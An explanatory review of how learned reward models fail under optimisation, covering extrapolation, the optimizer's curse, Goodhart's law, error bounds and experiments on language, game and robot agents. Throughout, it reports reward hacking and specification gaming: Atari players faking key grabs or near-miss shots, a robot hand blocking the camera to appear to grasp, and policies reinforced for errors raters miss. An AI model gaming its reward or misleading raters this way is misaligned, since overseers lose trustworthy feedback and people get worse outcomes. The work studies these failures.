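If a learned reward rises in a straight line, it has no peak, so the highest score is at the edge of what the policy can reach. This edge is the maximum answer length for a chatbot whose reward rises with length, and the limit of the motors for a robot whose reward rises with speed. Changing the limit would move this false peak, which would be a sign that the score came from extrapolation and not from anything raters liked. A reward that falls in a straight line gives very low scores to all behaviour far from the training data, including any that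 people would have loved.

If the predicted reward returns to the average rating away from the training data, whether optimisation encourages exploration depends on how well the policy can score with familiar behaviour. Suppose the average rating was 6.5. If familiar behaviour can earn an 8, optimisation will favour it, even if some unfamiliar behaviour deserves a 10. If familiar behaviour can earn only a 5, the reward model will score unrated behaviour higher, and optimisation will push the policy towards it.

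Rocha and colleagues suggest that predictions that drift towards a middling value may in some respects be more dangerous than those that follow a straight line to extreme values, because people are less likely to question a plausible number. That is a fair concern when a person reads each prediction. When a policy is trained to raise the score, however, the extreme predictions seem worse, because training moves the policy towards the highest scores it can find and seldom towards middling ones.

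The drift towards a best constant is also hard to apply to reward models fitted to comparisons. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores, so every constant fits them equally well and no single one is best. Even if the features of unfamiliar text shrink as they do for unfamiliar images, the result of Kang and colleagues doesn't determine whether the score would end up above or below the scores of ordinary answers.

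### How language reward models score unfamiliar text

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained reward models built from Llama 2 7B, an open language model, to predict 1 for a correct answer to a quiz question and 0 for a wrong one. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the original language model did badly on it. They used two versions of the training data, and in both, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in the first version and all wrong in the second. As new questions became less familiar, the reward models' predictions drifted towards 1 with the first version and towards 0 with the second, whether or not the answers were correct.

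The predictions therefore drifted towards the average reward of the unfamiliar training examples, which can be very different from the overall average. This drift can also make a reward model overestimate rewards. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded biographies and plot summaries with +2 for each true statement and −3 for each false one. A standard reward model fitted to answers written by GPT-3.5 greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar subjects. GPT-3.5's answers can include well-rewarded ones about subjects that Llama 2 knows little about, and these teach the reward model to give unfamiliar material a high score. Llama 2's own answers tended to be wrong on subjects it didn't know, and a reward model fitted to those answers did not overestimate the reward.

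The difference affected the language models the researchers then trained. Before reinforcement learning, 47% of the statements in the biographies were true. Training with the standard reward model raised this to 53%, and training with the more cautious one raised it to 64%. For plot summaries, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The reward models in these experiments learned from numerical scores, and the test questions were of the same type as the training questions. The results therefore concern gaps in a reward model's knowledge, and reward models could respond differently to strange or malformed text.

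In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply. There were about 128,000 replies for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Gemma 2. The tokens include word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code, so raters are unlikely to have seen most of them as answers to anything. Because the researchers tried every token, they could find the highest and lowest scores among single-token replies without guessing where to look.

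All ten models gave most tokens low scores and a few tokens much higher ones, and scores varied even among meaningless replies. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, "freedom" scored 3.4, the average token about −6.8, and the code fragment ".assertFalse" −11.4. The zero point is arbitrary, so these scores rank the tokens but don't show how an average token would compare with an ordinary full-length answer.

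A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, from the same developer, gave "LOVE" its highest score. It gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mainly to code. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, and "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the Llama model. Christian and colleagues think these words probably appeared disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. If so, the reward models applied a pattern from those answers to a harmless question, where it makes no sense.

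The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with people's, using more than 7,000 names of people, things and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia subjects they rank higher. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.55 between two reward models, which means they put about 78% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. It averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors, or about 65% of pairs. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first.

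The comparison with people is rough, because the visitors weren't a representative sample and saw pictures as well. The disagreement between models is harder to dismiss, since nine of the ten were among the top twenty on RewardBench. For the single-token replies, the language model each reward model was built from helped explain the differences, even after the researchers accounted for RewardBench rank. This agrees with the finding in *Helping or Herding?* that pretraining affects how reward models behave on new data.

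The reward models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones. The researchers tested this with three versions of the question, which asked for the "greatest", "best" and "worst" thing ever. More common words scored significantly higher in all ten models for "best", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst".

Pleasant words are common in English, which could explain the result for the first two prompts. When Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, the number of models showing a preference for common words fell to two for "best" and five for "greatest" but rose to eight for "worst", so the evidence for the preference is strongest for the negative question. Language models learn in pretraining to predict common words more often, and the researchers suggest that some of this carries over into the reward. Such a preference would lead a reward model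 to score unusual text somewhat lower, but the effect is too inconsistent to rely on.

Single tokens are also a very small fraction of the replies a policy can write. When the researchers searched for replies of two or three tokens in the Gemma model, they found that "LIFE" with a full stop and formatting asterisks scored 9.4, about twice as much as the best single token. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a top-ranked reward model gave random strings of tokens an average of −3.4 and answers by GPT-5 17.5, but that optimisation could find nonsense that scored well above the GPT-5 answers.

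## Why does optimisation seek out the places where the fit is wrong?

A search for high scores can produce nonsense even when nobody is trying to exploit the reward model's mistakes. An option can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it, so choosing the highest-scoring of many options favours overrated options as well as good ones.

### Picking the highest of many estimates

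Suppose a system must choose among 1,100 equally good options. The reward model has plenty of data on 1,000 of them, and its errors there are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. It has no data on the other 100, and its errors there have a standard deviation of 2. In both groups, a score is as likely to be too low as too high.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest-scoring familiar option scores about 0.65 too high. The highest of 100 draws averages 2.51, so the highest-scoring unfamiliar option scores about 5 too high. Familiar options outnumber unfamiliar ones ten to one, but the chance that a familiar option scores highest overall is less than one in a billion billion. Even a single unfamiliar option would score highest against the 1,000 familiar ones 37% of the time.

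This does no harm when all the options are equally good. But if the unfamiliar options are really 3 points worse than the rest, the system still picks one of them about 97% of the time and loses 3 points each time.

The size of the errors matters much more than the number of options. As *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes, the highest of N standard normal draws averages at most the square root of 2 log N, which grows very slowly with N. By that formula, it would take more than 10^135 familiar options for the best-looking one to score 5 points too high.

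*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces that paper's figures for equally good options. With three options, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten, by 1.54.

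The proof doesn't need normal errors. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is really best. Then

estimate(A) − true(A) ≥ estimate(A) − true(B) ≥ estimate(B) − true(B)

The first step holds because B is at least as good as A, and the second because A has the higher estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the first difference averages zero or more.

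Errors that all options share don't affect the choice between them. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is half a point too high on average. If both errors always go in the same direction, the average overestimate is zero.

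Selection can also make harmful changes look helpful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a system that keeps a change only if it measures an improvement. Suppose a change lowers true performance by one point and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point. The system accepts such a change about 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement is 1.53 points too high on average, so a loss of one point looks like a gain of about half a point.

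Testing the model on held-out data does not remove the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed papers that used a fitted model to choose a policy. In eleven of them (21%), the researchers tested the model's predictions on held-out data but reported the original model's estimate of how well the chosen policy would do. The paper also shows that neither accuracy nor calibration rules out false gains. Evaluating the policy with a second model fitted to separate data doesn't generally rule them out either. In the earlier example of answer length, a second straight line fitted to fresh ratings of short answers would overrate long answers just as the first one did.

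### Two limits on the damage

How much an error can cost depends on whether it is small everywhere or only small on average. Suppose first that the reward model is never wrong by more than e, in either direction, on any option. Let A be the option with the highest score and B the best option. Then

r(A) ≥ r-hat(A) − e ≥ r-hat(B) − e ≥ r(B) − 2e

The chosen option is therefore at most 2e worse than the best one. The limit is the same for ten options as for 10^470, and it doesn't depend on how thoroughly the system searches. If a reward model is always within 0.1 of the true reward, even unlimited optimisation loses at most 0.2 of true reward.

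Nobody can check a reward model on every possible answer, though. What developers can estimate is its average error on the kind of data they have. The policy produces each kind of behaviour with a different frequency, so its average error gives each case a different weight:

policy's average error ≤ largest ratio of policy frequency to data frequency × average error on the data

The policy's average error is the sum, over all cases, of the policy's frequency times the size of the error. Each of the policy's frequencies is at most the frequency in the data times the largest ratio of policy frequency to data frequency, so the policy's average error is at most that ratio times the average error on the data. If the policy does something that never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite and there is no limit.

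A reward model that is exactly right on 99.9% of cases in the data and 10 points too high on the remaining 0.1% has an average error of 0.01, which would look excellent in a test. But if a policy produces only the overrated cases, they occur 1,000 times as often as in the data, and the reward model's average error rises to 10.

Best-of-n sampling reaches the overrated answers gradually as n increases. It can return an answer only if that answer was among the n draws, so it multiplies the frequency of any answer by at most n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n never produces anything the original model couldn't write, and that its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's original probability and the number of draws. The figures below assume that the overrated answers in this example always get the highest score when they appear.

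| Answers drawn | Chance that at least one is overrated | Average error of the returned answer | Limit (n × 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.3 | 10 |

The limit is nearly exact for small n. With a thousand draws, a flaw that a random sample of a hundred answers would probably miss determines most of the output.

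The same ratio appears in a fairer way to test a policy, which uses real outcomes instead of the model's predictions. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) reweights held-out outcomes so that they represent the new policy. An outcome that the new policy produces 1,000 times as often as the old one counts 1,000 times as much. This method doesn't work where the data contain no outcomes to reweight.

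A large ratio can also lead optimisation to miss good behaviour, because a reward model can badly underrate a policy that the data barely cover. To guarantee that the chosen policy is close to the best one, the data must therefore cover both. Plain maximisation might choose any policy, so its guarantee needs data that cover all of them. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this condition with a weaker one that concerns only the best policy. The weaker condition is enough for methods that avoid poorly covered behaviour. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the number of examples needed then grows in proportion to the ratio for the best policy. If that ratio is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than the policy that collected the data.

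Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that choosing answers more cleverly can't remove this dependence. They measure the reward model by its average squared error on the original policy's answers. They measure coverage by taking the ratio of a better policy's frequencies to the original policy's and averaging it over the better policy's answers. For any method of choosing answers, there are cases in which it falls short of the better policy by at least

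¼ × √(coverage × average squared error)

In the example, the average squared error is 0.1% of 100, or 0.1. Multiplying this by a coverage figure of 1,000 gives 100, whose square root is 10, so the method can fall short by at least a quarter of that, or 2.5 points. This is a worst case, and a real reward model may have errors that are easier to avoid. Best-of-n can also provably get worse once n passes a threshold, so drawing more answers isn't a safe way to make up for a poor reward model.

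Comparison data need to cover the difference between two policies. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the coverage figure is zero if the target policy behaves exactly like the reference policy, because identical policies have no difference in score for the reward model to get wrong.

### When more optimisation makes things worse

The chosen option can be worse than its score suggests and still be better than the one it replaced. Whether true reward declines or only falls short of the score depends on the kind of error.

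Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high measure also selects for noise in the measure. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The other two categories involve interfering with the causes of the measure and facing agents who have goals of their own.

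*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. If the proxy is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average true reward of the options with a particular score:

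average r = overall average of r + (r-hat − overall average of r-hat) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If true reward has a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, the fraction is 0.8. An option that scores 10 points above average then has a true reward 8 points above average, and each further point of score adds another 0.8. The gap between score and true reward widens as the score rises, but the true reward never falls.

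*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to correct, because Bayesian statistics can account for it. Smith and Winkler also propose a Bayesian remedy, which is to combine each estimate with a prior belief and choose by the result. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities. But when the noise is equally large for every option, the correction shrinks all the scores by the same factor, which changes what the developer expects from the policy but not which policy is chosen.

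When some options have noisier scores than others, however, the same score can correspond to different true rewards on average. Suppose the 1,000 familiar and 100 unfamiliar options have the same errors as before, but the true rewards in both groups vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A familiar option that scores 3 is then worth 2.88 on average, while an unfamiliar option with the same score is worth only 0.6.

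| Reward model's score | Share of options with this score that are unfamiliar | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 17% | 1.66 |
| 3 | 58% | 1.55 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.94 |
| 5 | over 99% | 1.01 |

True reward rises, then falls by almost half as unfamiliar options displace familiar ones, even though every error is normally distributed and unbiased. It then rises again, but too slowly to recover. The highest-scoring option of the 1,100 scores about 5.6, but its true reward is about 1.1. If the system ignored the unfamiliar options, it would choose one with a score of about 3.3 and a true reward of about 3.2.

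Real errors outside the data are often worse than this, because they are consistently in one direction. Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two cases. In model insufficiency, the relationship is the same everywhere but the fitted model is too simple. Their example is a low-degree polynomial that leaves out higher terms because they are small in the observed region. The straight line through the length ratings fails in this way if readers' opinions follow a curve. In a change of regime, the relationship itself changes. Wind speed, for instance, depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. If readers suddenly lose patience at 600 words, even a perfect model of answers up to 400 words will be wrong beyond that length.

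Gao and colleagues saw a stand-in for true reward rise and then fall as they optimised language models. They think extremal Goodhart was mainly responsible, because the regressional formula on its own can't produce a fall. Their inference is reasonable but doesn't settle the cause, since it assumes that noise is the same size for all answers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that independent noise can also produce a decline if very large errors are common enough.

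True reward can fall even without noise or missing data. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) used small decision problems, such as moving around a grid, for which a computer could work out the best policy for any reward. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second random reward. As they optimised the proxy harder, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

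They explain this geometrically, representing a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. From a starting point inside the shape, moving in the proxy's direction also increases true reward, provided the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Once the policy reaches a side, it can only keep raising the proxy by moving along that side, which may lower true reward. An agent might first cut out wasted moves, which raises both rewards, and later be able to raise the proxy only by lowering true reward. The risk is greater when the two directions are further apart.

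This agrees with the limits above. The proxy's error in comparing a new policy with the old one is the change in how often the agent does each thing, multiplied by the proxy's error about that thing and summed over all the things it can do. This total is zero when the policy hasn't changed and can grow as the policy changes.

### Approximation or generalisation?

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Eli Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong, in a predictable direction, should be catastrophic. He would expect to lose some value where the model is wrong and keep the rest. John Wentworth answers that an approximate reward is safe as long as it is approximately right everywhere, because Goodhart problems are "about generalization, not approximation". He thinks human ratings don't meet that condition, since they are far from what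 people want in many situations.

Tyre objects with an example from his own life. At 20 he decided to maximise the number of pages he read per day, and he drifted towards lighter books that were faster to read. Page count was an imperfect measure of what he cared about, and optimising it got him little of what he wanted. He wouldn't describe this as a failure to generalise to some exotic category of easy books.

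Suppose a day with a demanding book means 20 pages and is worth 10 points, while a day with a light book means 100 pages and is worth 3. At half a point per page, the page count gives the right score for demanding books but a score 47 points too high for light ones. If he reads light books on 2 days in 100, the average error is 0.94 points, and the measure looks good. If he switches to light books entirely, he reads them 50 times as often, and the average error rises to 47.

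The page count was therefore never approximately right everywhere. Tyre suggests reading "approximation" as staying within some reasonable constant of the truth. With a constant of 47, the first limit allows a loss of up to 94 points, so it gives no protection. His example does not refute Wentworth's claim, because the claim applies only to measures that are accurate everywhere.

The example does count against the word "generalisation" if that means coping with new kinds of input. Light books were not new, and years of records about them wouldn't have helped, because a page count doesn't show what a page is worth. The damage came from a change in how often he read them. Wentworth's principle holds if generalising means staying accurate however often optimisation makes each kind of input occur, including inputs within the support of the data.

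The other half of the principle, that approximations have no Goodhart problem, is slightly too strong. If a reward model is off by up to e everywhere, the answer it scores highest can still have a true reward up to 2e below the best available. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this kind of loss, regressional Goodhart, as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It matters when a policy's best answers differ in true reward by less than 2e, because the reward model's ranking of them may then mostly reflect its errors.

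Tyre also suggests, more optimistically, that a capable system given a trillion varied examples of happy lives might learn a concept that leaves nothing important undetermined. It might still be wrong about details that don't matter, such as whether a mind runs on a brain or a computer. For a learned reward, e would have to stay small along every quality that affects the true reward, but could take any value along the others. Many examples wouldn't be enough to achieve this, because they would also have to vary independently in each quality that matters, and someone would have to know which qualities those were or be lucky. Wentworth also worries about the ratings themselves, since even a perfect fit would reproduce the raters' mistakes.

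In the comments, readers dispute whether it makes sense to describe a proxy as true reward plus an error. One points out that the difference between any two functions can be called an error, but this error will usually depend on the true reward. On a scale from 0 to 10, for example, the error can't be positive for an answer that deserves a 10 or negative for one that deserves a 0. Another replies that the description is natural when the proxy leaves out part of what people value, though he agrees that independence is a very strong assumption. The objection doesn't affect the two limits, which hold for any errors. It does weaken the regressional formula, because the conclusion that true reward never falls depends on independence.

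### False peaks and false troughs

Overestimates and underestimates have different consequences. In the derivation of the first limit, the reward model can overrate the chosen option by at most e and underrate the best option by at most e. Any option might be the chosen one, so overestimates have to be small everywhere. But the model can underrate every option except the best one by any amount without changing the guarantee.

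Wentworth also mentions that the approximation can be less accurate without causing harm where both it and the true reward are very low. If a terrible answer deserves −50 and the reward model gives it −10, the error is 40 points, but a system that can score 8 with another answer won't choose it. A reward model's average error includes these harmless mistakes in full, which is one reason it predicts the result of optimisation poorly.

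By this measure, a false peak (a bad option with a high score) is the more dangerous error. It is also easier to find, because the policy moves towards it and produces examples that people can see. Suppose a reward model scores an answer at 12 when its true value is 2, and scores the best alternative correctly at 8. The policy produces the bad answer and loses 6 points of true value each time. The loss stops if someone rates those answers and refits the reward model with the new ratings.

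Now suppose that the model gives 3 to an answer that deserves 9, and the alternative is still worth 8. The policy writes the alternative and loses only 1 point each time. But, as in the case that Freire and colleagues describe, ratings of the policy's answers can't correct the low score, because the policy doesn't write the underrated answer. If the developers correct the false peak after 100 answers, the total loss from it is 600 points. The loss from the false trough will exceed that after 601 answers.

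Gao and colleagues describe collecting fresh ratings during training as a way to reduce overoptimisation. In their simplified model, repeated refitting reduces the losses they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart but doesn't affect the regressional ones. The fresh ratings are of answers the current policy produces, so refitting should correct peaks much more reliably than troughs. A policy with some randomness will occasionally produce a low-scoring answer, but less often as training continues.

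Deliberate checks also find false peaks more easily than false troughs. A developer can look for false peaks by reading the highest-scoring answers, and a few dozen may be enough. Finding false troughs requires reading through low-scoring answers, most of which deserve their scores. Christian and colleagues scored every possible single-token reply, but that isn't feasible for full-length answers.

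People discover a false peak only if they look at the policy's behaviour and can tell that it is bad. Tyre describes how this can fail when people rate an AI system's output directly. Training discourages the misleading answers that raters catch and reinforces the ones they miss, so over time the remaining errors are those that raters find hardest to see. New ratings would confirm the high score of a false peak made up of such errors. Some behaviour, such as a robot breaking its own arm, also does lasting harm the first time, before people can correct the error.

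## What happened when game players and robots were trained on learned rewards?

If the arguments so far are right, optimisation will find a reward model's errors. To test this, researchers need a task whose true reward is known to them but hidden from the learner. Games and simulated robots are suitable because the game score or the simulator's records can serve as the true reward. In most of the experiments below, a program with access to the true reward replaced the human raters. It made no careless mistakes unless the researchers added them, so when training went wrong, bad ratings were usually not the reason.

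Two kinds of gap in the ratings can cause trouble, and many experiments mix them. Sometimes a whole region is missing. For example, no rated clip might show a feeding robot's spoon behind the patient's head. In other cases two features always occur together, such as reaching for a key and picking it up, so it's impossible to tell from the ratings which one earned the reward. Both features are then familiar, and only seeing one without the other is new. The remedy for a missing region is to collect ratings from it, while separating linked features requires examples in which one occurs without the other. A wider range of data won't help if the two still occur together.

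### Comparisons from early training only

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training. To test whether this mattered, they also ran a version that used only comparisons collected at the beginning. A program supplied the answers, 700 for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. The reward models fitted to this early data led to poor results. In Pong, where a player gains a point when the opponent misses the ball and loses one when the player misses it, the trained player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

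The researchers think this happened because a player visits different situations as it improves, so a reward model fitted to the early ones captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably showed many points lost and few won. If so, this is a case of a missing region. When the same number of comparisons was spread over training, the player did almost as well as when it learned from the real game score.

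### A new player and a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues trained players on nine Atari games, using up to 6,800 comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. Of these comparisons, 500 came before the main training and 6,300 during it. The players also learned from recordings of an expert. In most games, the reward model fitted to the program's comparisons agreed reasonably well with the game score on the trained player's own behaviour. The researchers then froze the reward model from each game's most successful run and trained a new player from scratch to maximise it.

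The new player did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward model guided it from the first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that DeepMind (2020) introduced, describes what the players were doing. In Hero, the player fired shots that narrowly missed a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, it moved as if to grab a key but never grabbed it. In Private Eye, it moved as if to capture a suspect but never did. In each game, the reward model rewarded the player for approaching an event, and the player learned to collect that reward without completing the event.

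Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing. Their reward models matched the game score more closely over 1,000 steps than over 25, the length of a clip. A comparison depends on each clip's total reward, so it doesn't show which step earned it. Suppose a player reaches towards a key in one step and takes it in the next. A reward model that gives 1 for reaching and 0 for taking predicts the same total as one that gives 0 for reaching and 1 for taking, except in the few clips that start or end between the two steps. If every reach in the data ends with the key in hand, the comparisons hardly distinguish the two models, but the first would reward a new player for reaching without taking the key.

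New comparisons kept arriving, so the original players didn't settle into these habits. Once near misses became common, the program compared them with better play, and the reward model changed. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. During ordinary training, though, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

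Human raters caused a different problem. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down deaths, which the game doesn't penalise, and the player became passive. In an experiment by Christiano and colleagues, also on the DeepMind list, a robot hand moved into position between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. People had rated that kind of behaviour favourably, so extrapolation doesn't explain these cases.

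McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, repeated the frozen-reward test to find out what makes learned rewards fail. In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner earns reward for forward speed minus a penalty for effort. They always used 2,000 comparisons and varied only the original runner's total practice between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount of practice, they fitted ten reward models and trained five new runners on each. When the original runner practised more, it did better but the new runners did worse.

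McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that a reward model fitted mostly to good running gives poor guidance to a beginner. A runner with plenty of practice soon runs well, so nearly all its clips show good running, whereas clips from the 1-million-step runs were spread over bad, middling and good running. In a small gridworld, however, giving the original learner more practice did not make new learners worse. If the hypothesis is right, the training data can lack ordinary clumsy behaviour, which every new learner has to pass through, as well as exotic behaviour that only a strong optimiser would find.

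Another of their gridworlds shows the effect of missing data more cleanly. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into two halves, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside half. The original learners mostly stayed there, so the comparisons often covered the outside half poorly. The reward network received each cell as a separate input, so its errors couldn't come from misleading visual features. For a cell that never appears in the data, the weights attached to its input keep their random starting values, so the prediction is close to arbitrary. The network predicted higher rewards for some outside cells than for any inside cell. When researchers trained new learners on a single reward network, some did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing.

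Every new learner trained on the average of five reward networks did at least as well as its original. Averaging five independent errors of similar size more than halves their standard deviation, so the highest false reward outside was less likely to exceed the real reward inside. Averaging helped by reducing the spread of the errors, which is what misleads an optimiser, as in the example with 1,100 options. It added no information about the outside cells beyond what each network already had.

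McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward works only for the policy that trained alongside it, the method has learned a policy and should not count as learning a reward. This may not matter to a developer who keeps the policy and discards the reward model, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm or another robot.

### Features that go along with success

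A reward model can also fail even when trained on tens of thousands of correct comparisons. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a robot arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers fitted each reward model to 52,326 error-free comparisons of behaviour that ranged from expert to random. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies with both rewards. In the table, the policy trained on the learned reward comes first in each pair.

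| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Predicted reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the reward models were accurate on held-out data. Weak policy training cannot be the explanation, because the reward models scored the bad policies above the good ones.

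In the feeding task, the main problem was a lack of training clips with the spoon behind the patient's mouth. Let d be the distance in centimetres from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The right reward for position would be −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward was closer to −d. The two are identical when the spoon is in front, as it was in most clips. With the spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth, −|d| gives −10, but −d gives +10. The trained robot brought the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

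The reaching task combined both causes. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but clips with faster joints tended to have slightly higher rewards. The reward model gave joint speed a small positive weight, and the trained arm folded itself up and spun. Suppose the weight was 0.01 per unit of speed. At a speed of 5, that adds 0.05 to the predicted reward, which would rarely change the outcome of a comparison. At a speed of 100, it adds 1 on every step. The weak correlation produced the wrong slope, and without clips of fast spinning to correct it, the slope continued until speed dominated the predicted reward. The networks used leaky ReLU units, so their predictions eventually follow straight lines, like those of ordinary ReLU networks.

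Tien and colleagues partly separated the causes by removing inputs that the true reward didn't use, such as joint angles and speeds. This greatly improved reaching, and the more of these inputs they left in, the worse the arm did. Removing them didn't help with feeding, because the reward should depend on the spoon's position relative to the mouth. That input had to stay, and the training data still didn't cover the region behind the head.

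Reward models that scored better on held-out data didn't reliably produce better policies. In the experiments with noisy labels, some reward models with 99.5% test accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data. Random errors in the comparisons also sometimes made policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high.

A reward model may not receive all the features it needs. In a separate set of feeding runs, the researchers hid the food particles from the reward model, and success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The task was still possible, because a policy with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward. More comparisons would not have fixed the reward model, because it couldn't detect the food.

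If a misleading feature causes the trouble, a developer could try to find that feature before training a policy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, did this with hand-made images and with saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an image affects the output. The learning task was easy because the reward models were trained directly on the true reward for an expert's steps. In one small gridworld, the agent earned 1 for covering a green goal block, which appeared in one of two corners, and 0 otherwise. The reward model received images from before and after each step.

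The correct rule needs both images, because the agent hides the goal when it reaches it. The saliency maps showed that the model's output depended almost entirely on the later image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model gave 0 if that image contained a goal block and 1 if it didn't. When they removed the goal, the output was close to 1, as if the agent had just arrived. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two, the output was close to 0. With many goals in view, it was strongly negative. In the expert's data, the goal disappeared only when the agent reached it, so this is a nearly pure case of linked features.

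The mistake did little harm in the first new environment Michaud and colleagues tried. In a grid with two goals, the model gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Policies trained on this reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. They point out that the result would be very different in a grid with an object that deletes the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

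In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward model relied mostly on the score display. The digits changed at the same moment as the reward, so the model only had to detect that change. Ibarz and colleagues had blacked out the display to prevent this. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the model relied on the ball's position. Without the display, the Seaquest rewards became very noisy, but a policy trained on them still scored 540, compared with 712 for one trained with the display visible. Training on the true reward gave 934 and 1,746 respectively. Inspecting the reward model correctly identified its reliance on the display but didn't predict how much this would matter, because many large changes in a reward barely affect which behaviour is best.

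### Visual reward models for robots

These studies used small networks fitted to one task. Robotics researchers now often use vision-language models, large networks that take both images and text and can judge whether a video shows a robot following an instruction. Such a model can provide a reward for a task it was never fitted to. An early warning came from a simpler visual reward, a classifier trained to tell images of a finished task from images of an unfinished one. According to the DeepMind list, a robot in 2019 was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker but instead moved its arm in a peculiar way, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0. The classifier's training data contained no examples of that kind of failure.

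In *RoboReward*, Lee and Wagenmaker (2026) tested open and commercial vision-language models as reward models on videos of real robots and found none that did well across all tasks. Their own 8-billion-parameter reward model trained a real robot better than a commercial Google model did, but not as well as rewards from people did.

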